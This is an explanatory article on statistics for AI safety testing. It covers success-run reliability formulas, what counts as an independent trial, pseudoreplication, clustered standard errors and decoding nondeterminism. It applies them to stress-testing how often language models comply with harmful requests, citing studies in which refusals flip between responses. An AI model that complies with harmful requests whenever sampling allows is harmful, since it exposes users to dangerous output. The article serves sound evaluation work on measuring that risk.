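# What counts as an independent trial when testing a single AI model

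## The success-run calculation and what it assumes

A success-run test is a reliability test that a product passes only if none of n trials fails. A trial is one observation that the tester counts as pass or fail. If all n trials pass, a short formula gives an upper limit on how often the product can plausibly fail, though the result cannot prove that it never fails. Manufacturers use such tests on heart-valve components, moulded car parts and many other goods.

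Anyone who has to show that an AI model is safe may be tempted to use the same arithmetic, because a tester can easily collect hundreds of a language model's responses to prompts and count the bad ones. But a factory tests many separately made items, while an AI developer usually tests one model. All of the model's responses come from the same learned parameters, often from closely related prompts or a single long conversation, so when one response goes wrong, others may be more likely to go wrong too. People therefore disagree about what counts as one trial, which determines what a test with no bad responses shows.

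Suppose a tester freezes one language model, writes down a rule the model must not break, and records 59 results, none of which breaks the rule. In a factory, 59 independent passes with no failure would support the standard claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of trials would pass, which engineers shorten to 95/95. Whether 59 clean results from one model support the same claim depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook in the formula.

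### Where the number 59 comes from

Let R be the probability that a single trial passes, which engineers call the reliability, and let p = 1 − R be the probability that it fails. Trials are independent if the outcome of one does not change the probability of the outcome of any other. In that case the probabilities multiply, so n passes in a row have probability R^n.

Now take a product with a failure rate of exactly 5%, so that R = 0.95. Its chance of getting through the whole test without a failure shrinks as the test grows. With 58 trials the chance is 0.95^58, or 0.0510. With 59 it is 0.0485. So 59 is the smallest number of trials at which such a product has less than a 5% chance of slipping through, and a worse product has a smaller chance still. For any confidence level C, the tester needs the smallest whole number n for which R^n is at or below 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

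n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C and R both at 0.95, the right-hand side is 58.4, which rounds up to 59 trials. The *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021), from the American standards body ASTM, gives the same figure, along with 29 trials for 95% confidence in 90% reliability and 299 trials for 95% confidence in 99% reliability.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (2009) defines confidence as a property of the procedure. If testers repeated the procedure many times under identical conditions, the limits they calculated at 95% confidence would hold in at least 95% of cases. Readers often misread "95% confidence" as a 95% probability that this particular product is good enough.

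A tester who already has n clean results can run the calculation the other way and ask for the largest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 59, the limit is 4.95% at 95% confidence, about 3.8% at 90%, and about 7.5% at 99%. ASTM regards all of these pairs of confidence level and limit as part of the conclusion and mentions a proposal that testers routinely report several of them.

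A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05 becomes np ≈ −ln(0.05) = 2.996, or p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and credited the formula to Hanley. They restricted it to series of more than 30 patients because it is less accurate for small n. At n = 10 it gives 30% where the exact limit is 25.9%, while at n = 59 it gives 5.1% against 4.95%. Its error is always on the cautious side. For other confidence levels C, the numerator becomes −ln(α), where α = 1 − C. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) state the rule in this form in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*.

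The limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so strong claims need many trials. At 95% confidence, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. Good products also often fail the test. Luko and Neubauer (2021), in *Building on Reliability*, point out that a product that only just meets the requirement passes with probability 1 − C, which is 5% at 95% confidence. A product with a true failure rate of 1%, a fifth of what the 95/95 claim allows, passes a 59-trial test 55% of the time.

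Testers can soften this by allowing one or two failures in a longer test. For 95/95, ASTM's guide gives 93 trials with one failure allowed and 124 with two. Falk and Meeker (2023), in *Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning and Sample Size Determination*, calculated the benefit for heart-valve components that must show 90% reliability at 95% confidence. A component with 99% true reliability passes a 29-unit test that allows no failures about 75% of the time, and a 46-unit test that allows one failure about 92% of the time.

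The tester has to choose the plan in advance, though. Someone who plans 59 trials, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 93 gives a product with a 5% failure rate two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing is about 7.5%, so the claim of 95% confidence is no longer true.

### What makes factory trials independent

The step from R to R^n is valid only if each trial ends in success or failure, the probability of success stays the same from trial to trial, and no trial's outcome affects another's. *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2* lists these conditions at the start of its first chapter. A factory has to do practical work to meet each of them.

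The success-run calculation begins with a written definition of failure, because without one there is nothing to count. ASTM's guide defines a failure as an item's not meeting "a well-defined requirement", which might be a number of load cycles, a dimension or a simple go/no-go check. Such a definition can be hard to write. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave the example of a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool". The label might describe this blanket or the average over a month's production. It might mean half by weight, in which case humidity matters. A blanket with a woollen bottom half and a top half of something else might or might not comply.

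Inspectors also make mistakes. If they flag good items as bad, a zero-failure test will almost never end with zero failures, so ASTM's practice advises them to verify every recorded defect. If they miss some of the bad items, the run looks cleaner than it is, and the tester has to raise the upper limit by dividing it by one minus the miss rate. If an inspector misses a fifth of all failures, the limit after 59 passes rises from 4.95% to 6.2%, and the 95/95 claim would need 74 passes. To keep misses rare, the same practice recommends "salting", in which a supervisor mixes genuine defects in among the items at random and checks that the inspectors catch them.

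The factory also tests separately manufactured units, each once. Under ASTM's practice, the tester records only one result per unit and selects units at random from a process in statistical control, meaning a process whose variation keeps the same pattern over time. Random selection matters because two units made one after the other may well resemble each other, having been made with the same worn tool or on the same warm afternoon. If the tester picks units at random from the whole output, a pass on one gives no information about whether the next one picked was made near a defective one. The effects of what all units have in common, such as the design and the machine settings, are already included in p.

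Even randomly selected parts are slightly dependent when the lot, a batch of items made under the same conditions, is small. Suppose one part in a lot of 20 is defective. The first part drawn has a 1 in 20 chance of being the defective one. If it is good and isn't put back, the chance for the second is 1 in 19. For this reason, the trade magazine Quality Digest derives the success-run formula for a lot of infinite size. A finite lot requires slightly fewer inspections. By ASTM's figures, a buyer who wants 95% confidence that no more than 1% of a shipment of 2,000 units is damaged must inspect 277 units, compared with 299 for an infinite process.

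### Why one lot, or one unit tested 59 times, does not qualify

Those 277 inspections support a claim about the 2,000 units in the shipment, but not about next month's shipment. Deming built his paper on this difference. He called a study enumerative if it aims to describe a definite collection of things, such as by counting the defective units in a lot, and analytic if it aims to improve future product by acting on the process that made them. To tell the two apart, he imagined inspecting everything. Inspecting every unit would answer an enumerative question, up to the limits of the inspection method, but an analytic question would still be open even after inspecting all of last week's product.

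Testing parts from a single batch can be badly misleading. For example, a plant might mould parts from batches of resin, half of them sound and half contaminated. No parts from the sound batches fail, but 10% of parts from the contaminated ones do, so 5% of the plant's parts fail in the long run. A tester who draws each of 59 parts from a different, randomly chosen batch will see no failures 4.85% of the time, as the formula predicts. A tester who draws all 59 from one randomly chosen batch will see no failures about half of the time, because half of the batches are sound. Those 59 passes show that the batch is probably sound, but they are weak evidence about the plant's overall failure rate.

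Deming went further and held that in an analytic problem it is impossible to compute the risk of a wrong decision. ASTM's practice does apply its limit to future output, but only "so long as the process remains in statistical control". The two positions are closer than they look, because the 59 results cannot establish that the process will remain in control. Evidence for that comes from engineering knowledge of the process and from watching it over time. If the process does not remain in control, the 95% figure no longer holds, and the size of the error cannot be determined from the test data.

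Testing one unit 59 times is the same mistake on a smaller scale. If 5% of a factory's switches never work and the rest always work, one switch pressed 59 times will pass every time with probability 0.95. The first press shows whether the switch works, so the other 58 add no information about the factory's defect rate. In the heart-valve tests that Falk and Meeker describe, each component has to survive its entire design life, which is 600 million load cycles in one of their examples. Testing 29 components then takes more than 17 billion cycles but counts as 29 trials.

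Industrial practice makes an exception for products that fail at a constant rate whatever their age, because outside shocks, not wear, cause the failures. For these products, ASTM's guide lets testers run fewer units for longer. To show with 95% confidence that a product fails no more than 2.5 times per 100,000 cycles, they need 119,829 cycles without a failure. They may divide these among the units as they like, so in principle one unit could run them all. But this method assumes that every unit has the same constant failure rate, so it cannot show whether units differ.

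### Terms for trials that resemble each other

Statisticians have terms for the cases between testing 59 fully independent units and testing one unit 59 times, and the resin plant can illustrate most of them.

Trials are *identically distributed* if they all have the same failure probability. *The Binomial Distribution*, a set of course notes, describes a factory test that does not meet this condition, in which the 15 products come from machines with different success rates. If the trials are independent, the upper limit is still valid for the average failure rate over the trials that the tester ran. A product of unequal success rates is never larger than the product of the same number of copies of their average, so unequal rates never make an unbroken run of passes more likely. For example, if one machine has a failure rate of 2% and another 8%, and the tester takes 30 parts from each, the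 chance of 60 straight passes is 4.5%, slightly below the 4.6% for 60 parts that all fail at the average rate of 5%. The limit may not hold for a customer who buys only from the worse machine.

*Conditionally independent* trials are independent once something they share is held fixed. Parts from a batch known to be contaminated fail independently, each with probability 10%. If nobody knows whether the batch is contaminated, the parts are no longer independent. Any part then has a 5% chance of failing before the test, but one failure shows that the batch is contaminated and raises the next part's chance to 10%.

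A *cluster* is a group of observations that share something, such as the parts from one resin batch. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than chance) to 1 (always the same). For pass/fail outcomes, it equals the variance of the failure rate between clusters divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. In the resin plant, the batch rates are 0% and 10%, so their variance around 5% is 0.0025. Dividing by 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.053. In the switch factory, where each switch is a cluster of presses, the intraclass correlation is 1.

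The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimated failure rate. For clusters of equal size m it is

1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would estimate the rate as well as the actual sample does. It equals the number of observations divided by the design effect. Sixty parts, ten from each of six resin batches, have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.053, or about 1.5, and an effective sample size of about 41. If all sixty come from one batch, the design effect is about 4.1 and the effective sample size falls to about 15. A correlation that looks negligible can therefore reduce the effective sample size by three quarters when clusters are large. For the switches, where the correlation is 1, the effective sample size is the number of switches.

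A tester can't estimate the intraclass correlation from a success run of 59 passes, because the outcomes don't vary, and so must get it from another source. An exact zero-failure limit for correlated trials also needs a model of how failure rates vary between clusters, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimated rate, not the chance of an unbroken run.

### From factory parts to one fixed model

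*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to certifying a single algorithm, which estimates customers' ages at shop tills. Letting a child through is a legal matter there, while stopping an adult is only an inconvenience. The paper counts each image of an under-age person as a trial. It calculates 58.4 trials for 95/95 and rounds up to 60, with larger sets of 600 and 1,500 images for stricter claims. The algorithm stayed the same from image to image, and the variation came from the people in the images.

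They called the calculation an empirical rule of thumb and made no strong claims about reliability or confidence, because real age-estimation software does not have the same chance of error on every image. A more important limitation, which they also acknowledged, is that they set the software's decision threshold after the test, just above the highest age it had estimated for any under-age person. The software therefore could not fail, but the 95% in the formula refers to a product that could have. As they noted, choosing the threshold afterwards can make the software look more reliable than it would with a threshold fixed beforehand.

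More things can count as a trial for a language model than for an image classifier, because a language model can give different responses to the same prompt. Colombi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Noorani and others on how many times to repeat a query to observe every answer a model can generate. In that work, the prompt stays fixed and each repetition is an observation. A tester could equally vary the prompt and take one response to each, or score each complete conversation once. Engineers have also long disputed whether the success-run calculation suits software at all, since every copy of a program contains the same faults.

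A *prompt family* is a set of prompts that come from one template, source or set of paraphrases. A *conversation*, or *run*, is a sequence of model steps that share a context, from a fresh start to an end. A *campaign* is a series of attempts in which a tester adapts each one to earlier results. The *judge* is the person or program that decides whether a response broke the rule. The table lists what each candidate could stand for in the factory scheme.

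| Candidate | As the lot, it would contain | As the unit, 59 trials would mean | A failure would then be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | every model version that comes out of it | 59 separate training runs | a run that yields a rule-breaking model |
| Model version | every response that the model could generate | 59 different versions | a version that breaks the rule at all, or more often than some set rate |
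| Prompt family | every prompt that fits the template or source | 59 families | a family in which any prompt tried leads to a breach |
| Prompt | every response that the model could give to it | 59 different prompts | a breach in the one response taken, or in any of several |
| Response | nothing smaller, unless the tester marks each sentence | 59 responses, to one prompt or to many | a response that breaks the rule |
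| Conversation | the responses within it | 59 fresh starts | a breach at any step before the end |
| Campaign | the attempts within it | 59 campaigns | a breach before the tester's time or budget runs out |
| Judge's verdict | nothing smaller | 59 verdicts, perhaps several on one response | a verdict of "broke the rule", whether right or wrong |

Most of these candidates are nested. A response belongs to a conversation, the conversation began with a prompt, the prompt may belong to a family, and all of them depend on one model version from one training run. Whichever level the tester picks as the unit, the trials still share the levels above it.

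The choice of trial changes the n in the formula. Suppose each of the 59 clean results is one response, and the responses come from ten prompts in two families. If each response is a trial, n is 59 and the upper limit on the failure rate is 4.95%. If each prompt is a trial, n is 10 and the limit is 25.9%. If each family is a trial, the limit is 77.6%, and if the model is the only trial, it is 95%. The first limit applies to the share of responses that break the rule, the second to the share of prompts that lead to a breach, the third to the share of families that do, and the fourth to the share of models from the same kind of training that would fail such a test.

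## The view that every response is a trial

People who count every response as a trial argue that users receive individual responses, each of which either breaks the rule or doesn't, so the rate per response describes a user's exposure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses this rate to forecast failures. If users send Q prompts and a fraction p of the responses fail, the expected number of failures is Q × p. At a failure rate of 5%, 100,000 prompts lead to an expected 5,000 bad responses. The formula holds even when responses are correlated, because expected values add either way, although Broadwater says it assumes independence. Correlation only affects how far the actual count is likely to stray from 5,000. The rate per response is therefore a sensible quantity to estimate even if responses are not independent.

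The argument that responses are independent is based on how a model produces them. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Once the tester fixes the model, the prompt and the temperature, every possible response has a definite probability, and the prompt's failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that break the rules. A response that starts from a fresh context and has its own random draws does not depend on earlier responses. Two such responses to one prompt are therefore conditionally independent given the prompt, meaning that whether one breaks the rules does not change the probability that the other does.

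On this view, it doesn't matter that there is only one model. Unlike the switch pressed 59 times, a model can refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. Broadwater saw models do this with the same prompt and settings. A frozen model also doesn't wear out, because responding doesn't change its parameters. In this way it resembles the products with constant failure rates that engineers may test on a single unit. A tester whose claim is about this one model doesn't need to know whether units differ.

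### What a clean run proves about a fixed list of prompts

Suppose a tester writes down N prompts before the test and collects k fresh responses to each. Let p_i be the failure rate of prompt i. The chance that all k responses to that prompt pass is (1 − p_i)^k. The draws for different prompts are separate too, so the chance of no failure anywhere is

(1 − p_1)^k × (1 − p_2)^k × … × (1 − p_N)^k

The tester doesn't know the individual rates, which may differ widely. But as with the two machines of unequal quality, this product is never larger than (1 − p̄)^(Nk), where p̄ is the average of the N rates.

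If two prompts have failure rates m − d and m + d, the chance that one response to each passes is (1 − m + d)(1 − m − d), which equals (1 − m)² − d². Moving the two rates closer together without changing their sum makes d smaller and the product larger. If the rates in the whole list are not all equal, at least one is above the average p̄ and at least one is below it. Moving these two towards each other by equal amounts until one reaches p̄ keeps the average the same, increases the product of the pass rates, and gives one more prompt the rate p̄. After at most N − 1 such moves, every prompt has the rate p̄ and the product is (1 − p̄)^N, so the original product can't have been larger than that. Raising both sides to the power k gives the result.

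If the average failure rate on the list were above 1 − 0.05^(1/(Nk)), the chance of no failures in Nk responses would be below 5%. The tester can therefore count all Nk responses in the success-run formula and get a valid 95% upper limit on that rate. Fifty-nine responses without a failure give a limit of 4.95%, whether they come from 59 prompts or from one.

The limit is also conservative when some prompts fail more often than others. With ten prompts and six responses each, a test with no failures gives a limit of 4.87%. If every prompt fails 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures is 4.6%. If nine prompts never fail and the tenth fails half of the time, the average failure rate is still 5%, but that chance drops to 0.5^6, or 1.6%. The limit applies only to the average. For any one prompt, six responses without a failure rule out only failure rates above 39%.

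The argument needs the same k for every prompt. Suppose a tester collects 58 responses to a prompt that never fails and one response to a prompt that fails half of the time. The average of the two rates is 25%, yet the test finds no failures half of the time, so a limit of 4.95% on that average would be far too low. The 59 responses instead limit an average that weights each prompt by its number of responses, which is 0.85% here. The same proof shows this if the tester lists each prompt once for every response it received. A tester who knows how often users send each prompt can allot responses in the same proportions, so that the limit applies to the average failure rate across users' requests.

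The proof covers only the prompts on the list. Fifty-nine clean responses to a request for a cake recipe support a limit of 4.95% on the failure rate for that request, but no limit for requests about explosives. Collecting more responses per prompt tightens the limit only for those prompts. A claim about a wider population of prompts also needs an argument about how the tester chose the listed ones.

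### Two studies that count every response

Broadwater applies this view in two papers, published in February and April 2026. Both describe a method called Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, which is inspired by the stress tests engineers run on hardware. Safety benchmarks usually collect one to three responses per prompt. Broadwater collects up to 100 and treats each one as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure.

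A calibration stage tested Gemma 3N E4B, a small model from Google, on 20 prompts, with 100 responses to each prompt at every temperature. About 5.5% of responses failed at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses, and any response it did not label safe and coherent counted as a failure. This included incoherent text and harmless answers that did not explicitly refuse a harmful request.

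The main stage compared four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Broadwater collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. According to the February paper, there were about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the public benchmark AIR-BENCH, which makes 9,000 responses per model at temperature 0. If none of the 9,000 had failed, the success-run limit would have been 0.033%. But 19.5% of Gemma's responses failed, as did 7.8% of GPT-OSS's. In the paper's tables, the rate of harmful responses alone is 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS, although the text at one point gives 6.3% and 1.0%.

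The February and April papers should count as one piece of evidence because they almost certainly share data. The April paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports the same calibration model and three failure rates as the February paper, and the same four models, temperatures and numbers of responses. The April paper puts the main list at about 225 prompts, and the February paper puts it at 90. The smaller figure is more credible. At these numbers of responses, 225 prompts would have required 153,000 responses in the main stage and 90 would have required 61,200, while the February paper counts 72,620 judged responses in all its experiments.

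Both papers conclude that benchmarks with few responses per prompt understate the risk, because the measured failure rate started near zero and rose as responses accumulated. Independent trials would not behave like that, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has the same 5% chance of failing on its first response as on its hundredth. The chance that a given prompt fails at least once does grow with the number of responses, but that is different from the failure rate. In the calibration stage, luck could explain why no first responses failed. By the proof above, 20 prompts with an average failure rate of 5.5% have up to a 32% chance of all passing their first response.

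The main stage results are harder to explain this way. With three responses per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 on a scale where a safe response earns 1, a missing refusal 0.5 and everything else 0. Applying that scale to the labels from 100 responses per prompt gives about 0.88 and 0.92. More responses to the same prompts should make an estimate more precise, not move it by as much as ten points. Something else probably differed between the two runs, perhaps the judging.

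Broadwater calls independence a modelling abstraction and warns that positive correlation would make the effective sample size smaller than the number of responses. The paper's error bars don't rely on responses being independent. Broadwater calculated them by repeatedly redrawing whole prompts from the list, and the widest interval for each model extended between 4 and 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate. For 9,000 independent responses with a failure rate of 7.8%, the interval would extend only about half a point on either side. That narrower interval suits a claim about the prompts on this list, while a claim about prompts in general calls for the wider ones.

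### When the random draw is missing or shared

The argument so far assumes that each response has its own random draw. At temperature 0 there is no draw, because the software always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, each prompt has only one possible response, and its failure rate is either 0 or 1. The proof still holds, because a list with even one failing prompt could never produce a clean test, so a clean test shows that the failure rate on the list is zero. But one response per prompt would have shown the same thing, since the other 99 are copies. A tester who reported 9,000 trials would have seen only 90 different responses. The test also would not have measured the failure rates that users face when they run the model at temperature 0.7.

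A shared draw is worse, because it makes the limit wrong even for the list. The random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose a prompt fails 5% of the time and a tester requests 59 responses at temperature 1, all with the same seed. If nothing else varies, the responses will be identical, and the test will find no failures 95% of the time, compared with 4.85% if the responses were independent. Fixed seeds are useful for debugging, and serving software increasingly supports them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a per-request seed that makes responses repeatable even above temperature 0.

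Reusing a seed across prompts can make the responses correlated. If the software restarts the random number generator for every request, the same number helps to choose the first token of every response. An unlucky number could then push several responses towards compliance, so multiplying the probabilities for different prompts would no longer be valid. Giving every response its own seed avoids this.

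Stored answers have the same effect as a fixed seed. Some services and test programs save a response and return it when the same prompt arrives again, so a hundred requests may yield only one draw. Broadwater looked for this by checking that repeated requests gave different texts, and noted that different texts don't guarantee independence. Two separate draws can also easily produce the same short refusal word for word, so a tester who discarded duplicates would throw away valid trials, mostly passes. Prefix caching saves only the server's processing of the prompt, so each response is still a new draw.

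### Why temperature 0 still varies

In practice, a model at temperature 0 often gives different responses to the same prompt. The underlying cause is that computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding matters. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that the order changes mostly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The order depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, so a user's response can change because of how many other people are using the service. A common explanation is instead that graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. The paper showed that this is mostly not what happens,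 and that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives identical results each time.

The researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With routines rewritten to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also cause differences.

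One of Broadwater's checks is therefore puzzling. The April paper reports 100 unique responses out of 100 for every prompt and temperature, including temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab found only 80 different texts among 1,000 much longer responses, though the comparison is loose because the models and servers were different. Still, either the decoding was not really greedy or the check counted records instead of texts, although the February paper refers to distinct output strings.

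The variation at temperature 0 doesn't behave like a fresh random draw. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choice of token at 32,640 points in text, with and without 31 other sequences in the batch. The choice changed at 62 points (0.19%), always where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. Running each sequence alone a second time changed nothing, and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the variation as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than noise.

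In a success-run test of a model, server load corresponds to the resin batch. Suppose a prompt leads to a breach only when the server is quiet, which is 5% of the time. A tester who sends it 59 times in one busy afternoon will see 59 passes, all under the same serving condition. Sending the requests at different hours over many days brings the trials closer to the independence that the formula assumes.

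How much this matters depends on how often the verdict changes, not just the wording. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, where the seed should have no effect, between 5% and 12% of prompts received different labels across the five responses, depending on the model. At temperature 1, 13% to 24% did. But the labels had three levels (refusal, partial help and compliance), so a change could be smaller than a switch between refusal and compliance. Larsen also attributes at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model at temperature 0 to noise in the judge that assigned the labels.

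In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested batching more directly, using three small models at temperature 0. Under automatic scoring, changing the batch conditions appeared to alter 0.51% of the safety labels. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. One person did this review, so the figure is rough. The evidence that batching can cause such changes is stronger. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspect cases, 22 changed again under standard software, and none did with routines whose results don't depend on batch size.

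An effect of 0.16% is negligible beside a 95/95 claim, but it is about five times the 0.033% limit that 9,000 clean responses would support, so a tester claiming a limit that low can't ignore it. But not every change is a new failure. In Kadadekar's larger comparison of 15 models, changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered changes from refusal to compliance by 159 to 81.

Above temperature 0, the random draws differ from response to response, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that batching may still shift the probabilities from which they come. All responses collected under one load would share that shift. A developer can remove it by using routines whose results don't depend on batch size, though LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own software. The test then describes the deployed service only if that service uses the same routines. Kadadekar advises testing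 refusals with the batch settings and software that users will get.

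## The view that every prompt, or family of prompts, is a trial

Users will send a model many requests that no tester has tried, and the limit for a fixed list of prompts doesn't cover them. People who count each prompt as one trial therefore hold that a statistical claim about untried prompts requires the tester to draw prompts at random from the population of interest, as an inspector draws parts from a production process. Each drawn prompt is then one trial. Further responses to the same prompt show more about that prompt but little about the rest of the population.

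Suppose 5% of the prompts in a population always lead to a breach and the others never do. A tester who draws ten prompts and collects 100 responses to each will see no failures 60% of the time, because 0.95^10 is about 0.60. If the tester sees no failures and counts all 1,000 responses as trials, the upper limit on the failure rate will be 0.3%, when the true rate is 5%. The extra 990 responses add no information, because each prompt always gives the same result.

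### The same error in ecology and psychology

Ecologists call this error pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagined a researcher who wants to know how fast maple leaves decay at a depth of one metre in a lake. The researcher places eight net bags of leaves at one spot at that depth and measures the loss a month later. The average describes that spot but does not show how decay varies from place to place at the same depth. If the researcher puts eight more bags at one spot ten metres down and finds a significant difference, that is evidence of a difference between the two spots, not between the two depths. Hurlbert regarded the bags as measuring instruments and the locations as the experimental units.

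Hurlbert called the error pseudoreplication and found it in 27% of 176 experimental studies published since 1960, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. He stressed that the fault lies in the combination of design and analysis, not in the design alone. Eight bags at one spot support a conclusion about that spot, just as 59 clean responses to one prompt support a limit for that prompt. The error is to apply the result to a larger space than the researcher sampled. A later commentary, *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (Hurlbert, 1993), lists three forms of pseudoreplication, including one called "sacrificial". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, describes this form as pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent. Counting 1,000 responses to ten prompts as 1,000 trials is an example.

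Psychologists had a similar argument about words. In a typical experiment, researchers time participants as they read a list of words or sentences. Researchers tested whether their results would hold for new participants, but treated the words on the list as if they were the whole language. Herbert Clark (1973) called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" and argued that anyone making a claim about language in general must treat the words, like the participants, as a random sample. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* that his critique had a profound effect on how researchers analysed such experiments.

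Researchers often ran one test for participants and another for words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases either test alone could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which is at least half the time for a test set at 5%. They also found that stricter tests, which allow for variation in both, are very conservative when the words differ little from one another. Counting only prompts as trials is also very conservative when the prompts differ little.

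### Miller's clustered standard error

The idea reached language-model testing in November 2024 with Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, took his method from the social sciences and cites neither Hurlbert nor Clark. He asks the reader to suppose that the questions in a test come at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The score on a question then has two parts, its own average score x and a random part that depends on the particular response. If a tester collects K responses to each of n questions, the variance of the average score is

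(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ from one another, and E[σ²] is the average variance of single responses to the same question. Collecting more responses per question reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, the questions' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one response per question, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Even unlimited responses per question therefore reduce the variance no more than tripling the number of questions, with one response each, would. In the report's terms, the intraclass correlation here is 1/3, and the effective sample size can never exceed the number of questions divided by that correlation.

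Miller warns against pooling all the responses and calculating an ordinary standard error, because the responses to one question are not independent draws. The ordinary standard error measures the typical distance between the average of n independent scores and the true average. When questions come in related groups, he replaces it with

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

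SE² is the square of the ordinary standard error. In the second term, s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average of all the scores. For every pair of different questions in the same cluster, the formula multiplies the two scores' differences from the average. The product is positive if both scores are above the average or both are below it, and negative if one is above and the other below. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If scores within each cluster are always the same, each cluster counts as a single observation.

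The same formula works for several responses to one prompt. Suppose a model answers six prompts ten times each, failing every time on one prompt and never on the others. The failure rate is 1 in 6. The ordinary standard error is 4.9 percentage points, which is too small because it treats the 60 responses as independent. The failing prompt has 90 ordered pairs of responses, and the product of the two deviations from the mean is 25/36 for each pair. The other five prompts have 450 pairs, each with a product of 1/36. The products sum to 75, and dividing by 60² gives 0.0208. Adding this to the square of the ordinary standard error and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 15.2 points, about what six independent results would give.

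Miller also calculated both errors for Anthropic models on real benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension with several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains school maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column of the table divides the number of questions by the design effect, which is the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size |
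|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

These benchmarks measure ability, so a safety test could have quite different ratios. But they show that clustering can matter a great deal or hardly at all, even for two tests of the same kind. Counting only the clusters would understate the information in all three benchmarks.

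The formula doesn't help when a test has no failures, so that case requires a separate argument. If every response passes, every score equals the average, so both terms and the standard error are zero.

### The limit after a clean test

Suppose a tester draws G prompts independently from a population and collects m fresh responses to each. The failure rate of the i-th prompt, p_i, is random because it depends on which prompt is drawn. Its average over the population is p, the rate the tester wants to limit.

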